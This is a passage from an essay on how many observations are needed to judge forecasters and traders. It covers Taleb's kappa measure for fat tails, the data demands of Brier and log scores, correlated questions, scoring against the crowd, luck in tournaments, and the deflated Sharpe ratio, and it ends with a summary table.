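The tail index describes only the far tail, and two distributions with the same α can need different amounts of data. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure, κ (kappa), that covers the whole distribution at the sample size actually available. Let M(n) be the average distance between the sum of n observations and its expected value. Then κ is the number that satisfies

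M(n) / M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

For a bell curve, M(n) grows with the square root of n, so κ = 0. At κ = 1, M(n) would grow as fast as n, and more observations would not make the average more accurate. For two observations, κ is 0.21 for an exponential distribution, 0.29 for a Student t with α = 3 and 0.47 for a Pareto with α = 3. The Pareto figure falls to 0.28 for 100 observations, as the distribution of the average slowly approaches a bell curve. Taleb warns that confidence intervals based on a bell curve are highly unreliable when κ is above 0.15.

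He then gives a rule for the number of observations, n, that would make an average as accurate as n_g observations from a bell curve with the same M(1):

n = n_g^(1/(1 − κ)).

By this rule, the Student t needs 120 observations to match 30 from a bell curve, and the Pareto with α = 3 needs 543. But the rule doesn't follow from the definition. If the sum's error grows as n^(1/(2 − κ)), the average's error shrinks as n^(−(1 − κ)/(2 − κ)), and setting this equal to n_g^(−1/2) gives

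n = n_g^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)),

which is much smaller. The Student t provides an independent check. It has a finite variance, so in large samples its average behaves like a bell curve's, and a direct calculation shows that it needs π/2, or 1.57, times as many observations. Matching 30 should therefore take no more than about 47, not 120.

The last column below uses the definition and allows for the change in κ as the sample grows.

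| Distribution | κ for two observations | Observations by Taleb's rule | Observations by his definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Student t, α = 3 | 0.29 | 120 | about 44 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.47 | 543 | about 60 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.59 | 4,300 | about 120 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.72 | 220,000 | about 440 |
| Pareto, α = 1.25 | 0.83 | 430 million | about 9,500 |

Taleb says more than a billion observations are needed for the 80/20 Pareto distribution (α = 1.16), but the definition gives about 370,000. This correction makes moderately fat tails look manageable, but a few hundred results are still too few to judge a trader or an insurer when α is close to 1.

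The table also shows how many more forecasts a competition needs if it squares the errors. If forecast errors have a Pareto tail with α = 3, an average absolute error needs about 60 forecasts to be as reliable as an average of 30 bell-curve results. Squaring the errors lowers α to 1.5, so an average squared error needs about 440 forecasts.

### Yes-or-no scores can be slow too

Taleb says that a series of yes-or-no forecasts converges very rapidly to a bell curve, however fat-tailed the underlying quantity, which is true for events that happen fairly often. For a rare event with probability p, the error in its observed frequency over n questions is about 1/√(np) as a share of the true probability. If the event has a 1-in-1,000 chance, 10,000 questions will produce about ten occurrences and a relative error of about 32%, compared with 1% for 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Reducing the rare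 event's error to 10% would take 100,000 questions.

If the event never happens in n questions, the results rule out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 3/n. A thousand questions without the event are therefore still compatible with a probability of 0.3%, three times the actual 0.1%.

Taleb's appendix adds that the Brier score has thinner tails than a bell curve because its kurtosis is below 3. That holds if the stated probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case a single score has a kurtosis of 2.1. But for forecasts at the extremes, the same appendix has a formula that amounts to

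kurtosis = 3 + (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (n × p(1 − p)).

The kurtosis for one question is above 3 whenever p is below about 21% or above about 79%. For a 1-in-1,000 event, it is 998 for one question, 13 for the average of 100 questions and 3.1 for the average of 10,000. The formula is exact for a forecaster who always states the correct base rate, because each score then has only two possible values. Taleb is right that the Brier score always has a finite variance, but that doesn't make a few hundred questions enough.

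The log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gave a 0.01% chance to an event that then happens loses 9.2 points on that one question, about as many as on 13 questions answered with 50%. An evaluator can limit this loss by setting a minimum probability that forecasters may state, but can then no longer distinguish between probabilities below that minimum.

The log score needs about as much data as the Brier score for moderate probabilities, but it can need less for rare events. Detecting a 10-point error in a forecast about a fair coin takes 770 questions with the log score and 784 with the Brier score. Showing that a forecast of 0.1% is worse than a correct forecast of 1% takes about 2,100 questions with the log score and about 3,800 with the Brier score. In the second case, both scores depend on how often the event happens. The 1% forecast gets the better Brier score if the event happens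 on more than 0.55% of the questions, and the better log score if it happens on more than 0.39%. The log score needs fewer questions because its threshold is further from the true rate of 1%.

### Questions that share a cause

All these numbers assume independent results. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results within a group. Then n questions are worth only

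n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, they are worth 18. If all 100 depend on one cause and ρ = 0.2, they are worth about five, and adding another thousand questions of the same kind would hardly change that.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who forecasts US politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is an even contest. That person could pick a winner and answer every question as if the pick were certain. In the simplest case, there are 50 questions and the election decides them all. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. The gambler says 0% or 100% each time and scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but the gambler has a 50% chance of ranking first with 50 perfect answers. A standard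 error calculated as if the 50 results were independent would make those answers look like overwhelming evidence of skill.

The simplest remedy is to average the score differences within each group, then treat each group as one result. The same applies to repeated scores on one question, because a forecast left unchanged for 100 days gets 100 daily scores from a single outcome.

### Scoring before the outcome is known

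Even short-term questions take months to resolve, so researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts sooner. Himmelstein (2021) describes scoring forecasts against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome, because an average of many forecasts tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasters. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2025) argue for faster scoring in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*.

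A simple model shows why early scoring can save so much data. Suppose an evaluator scores forecasts against the crowd's forecast a month later, which is right on average but misses the true probability by a standard deviation of u. The squared-error calculation is the same as before, with u² in place of p(1 − p):

n = 31.4 × u² / δ².

If u is 10 points, detecting a 10-point error takes about 31 questions instead of 784. When the true probability is 50%, the outcome is always 50 points away from it, because an outcome can only be 0 or 1. A good crowd forecast is much closer to the true probability.

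Scoring against the crowd's later forecasts no longer reduces the number of forecasts needed if the crowd is biased. When the true chance is 50% and the later crowd says 60%, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who correctly says 50%, and one who says 70% ties with the correct forecaster. The method works worst for the people tournament organisers most want to find, who know something the crowd never learns. If the crowd does learn it, the method rewards whoever knew first. Telling these cases apart requires occasional checks against real outcomes.

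Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five categories, roughly from most to least closely correlated with skill: past accuracy, agreement with the crowd, behaviour such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and expertise. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test of the same name, meant to replace months of forecasting. Such a test can shorten the list of candidates, but an evaluator who has to trust someone's probabilities will still want to score some of them.

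### Picking the best of many

An evaluator who picks the best scorer from many forecasters also picks the luckiest of those with similar skill. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that if 200 people answer ten questions, the top three may owe their rank as much to luck as to skill.

Aldous shows that luck can matter even more than this. He simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best contestants never won.

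If 100 events each have a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% each time and is certain to have a total squared error of 25. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected total of 29, but has a 1.8% chance of guessing the right direction at least 61 times and finishing below 25. Among 100 such people, there is an 83% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate forecasters vary enough that one of them can win by luck.

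The result depends on assumptions that Aldous calls unrealistic. His contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. When he raised the errors to between 15 and 45 points, so that nobody was close to perfect, better forecasters won more often, but the very best still won less often than one might expect.

The best protection against mistaking luck for skill is a second round with new questions. The lucky guesser above has the same 1.8% chance of beating the perfect forecaster in that round. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters passed this kind of test by staying highly accurate over hundreds of questions for two years after being selected, which is much stronger evidence of skill than a single win.

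Traders face the same problem when they test many strategies on old data. With no skill, a Sharpe ratio measured over five years has a standard deviation of 1/√5 = 0.45. The best of 45 independent strategies is then on average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, or 1, and the chance that at least one reaches 1 is about 44%. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, summarises a 2013 paper by Bailey and three colleagues as showing that trying 45 or more strategies on five years of data almost guarantees a ratio of 1 by luck, which overstates the chance a little. Even at 44%, the best strategy's record is nearly worthless to someone who doesn't know about the other 44.

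*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for both the number of strategies tried and the shape of the returns. In effect, it raises the benchmark SR* from zero to the ratio expected from the best of that many unskilled strategies. An evaluator can apply the correction only if the developer reveals how many strategies they tried.

A cruder correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of forecasters tested. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) ran this kind of check on the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough closed market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it significantly after the correction. But dividing 5% by 527 raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.9, so detecting the same difference takes almost three times as many questions. Some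 of the forecasters could therefore be slightly better than the market but have answered too few questions to show it.

### Numbers for each measure

A quick result is no use if the score measures the wrong thing. The publisher gains an average of $31,000 a book, although 95% of the books flop. About ten books are enough to show that an adviser who calls every book a flop is right more often than a coin toss, but a publisher who stopped on that evidence would give up a profitable business. It takes about 400 books to show that publishing is profitable, because the profit per book has a standard deviation of $222,000.

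The table assumes independent results, 5% significance and 80% power unless it says otherwise.

| Measure | Distribution of a single result | What the evaluator wants to know | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Right or wrong | Whether 55% is better than 50% | 784 calls |
| Brier score, same questions | Between 0 and 1 | Whether a forecast of a 50% event is off by 10 points | 784 questions |
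| Brier score, same questions | Between 0 and 1 | Whether it is off by 5 points | About 3,100 questions |
| Brier score, different questions | Between 0 and 1 | Whether someone's forecasts of varied events are off by 10 points | About 6,700 questions each |
| Log score, same questions | No lower limit | Whether a forecast of a 50% event is off by 10 points | About 770 questions |
| Observed frequency | Yes or no, with a 1-in-1,000 chance | The true chance, with a standard error of 10% of its value | About 100,000 questions |
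| P&L, $1 contracts at 50 cents | Two fixed amounts | Whether an edge of 5 cents is real | Nearly 800 bets |
| P&L, yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 | Bell curve | Whether the average return is above zero | About 31 years |
| P&L, yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 | Fixed gain, with a 1% monthly chance of a crash | Whether the average return is above zero | About 92 years |
| Average absolute error | Pareto, α = 3 | The average, as accurately as from 30 bell-curve results | About 60 forecasts |
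| Average squared error | Pareto, α = 1.5 | The same | About 440 forecasts |
| Average loss | Pareto, α = 1.16 | The same | About 370,000 losses |
| Average loss | Pareto, α of 1 or less | The average | No number is enough |
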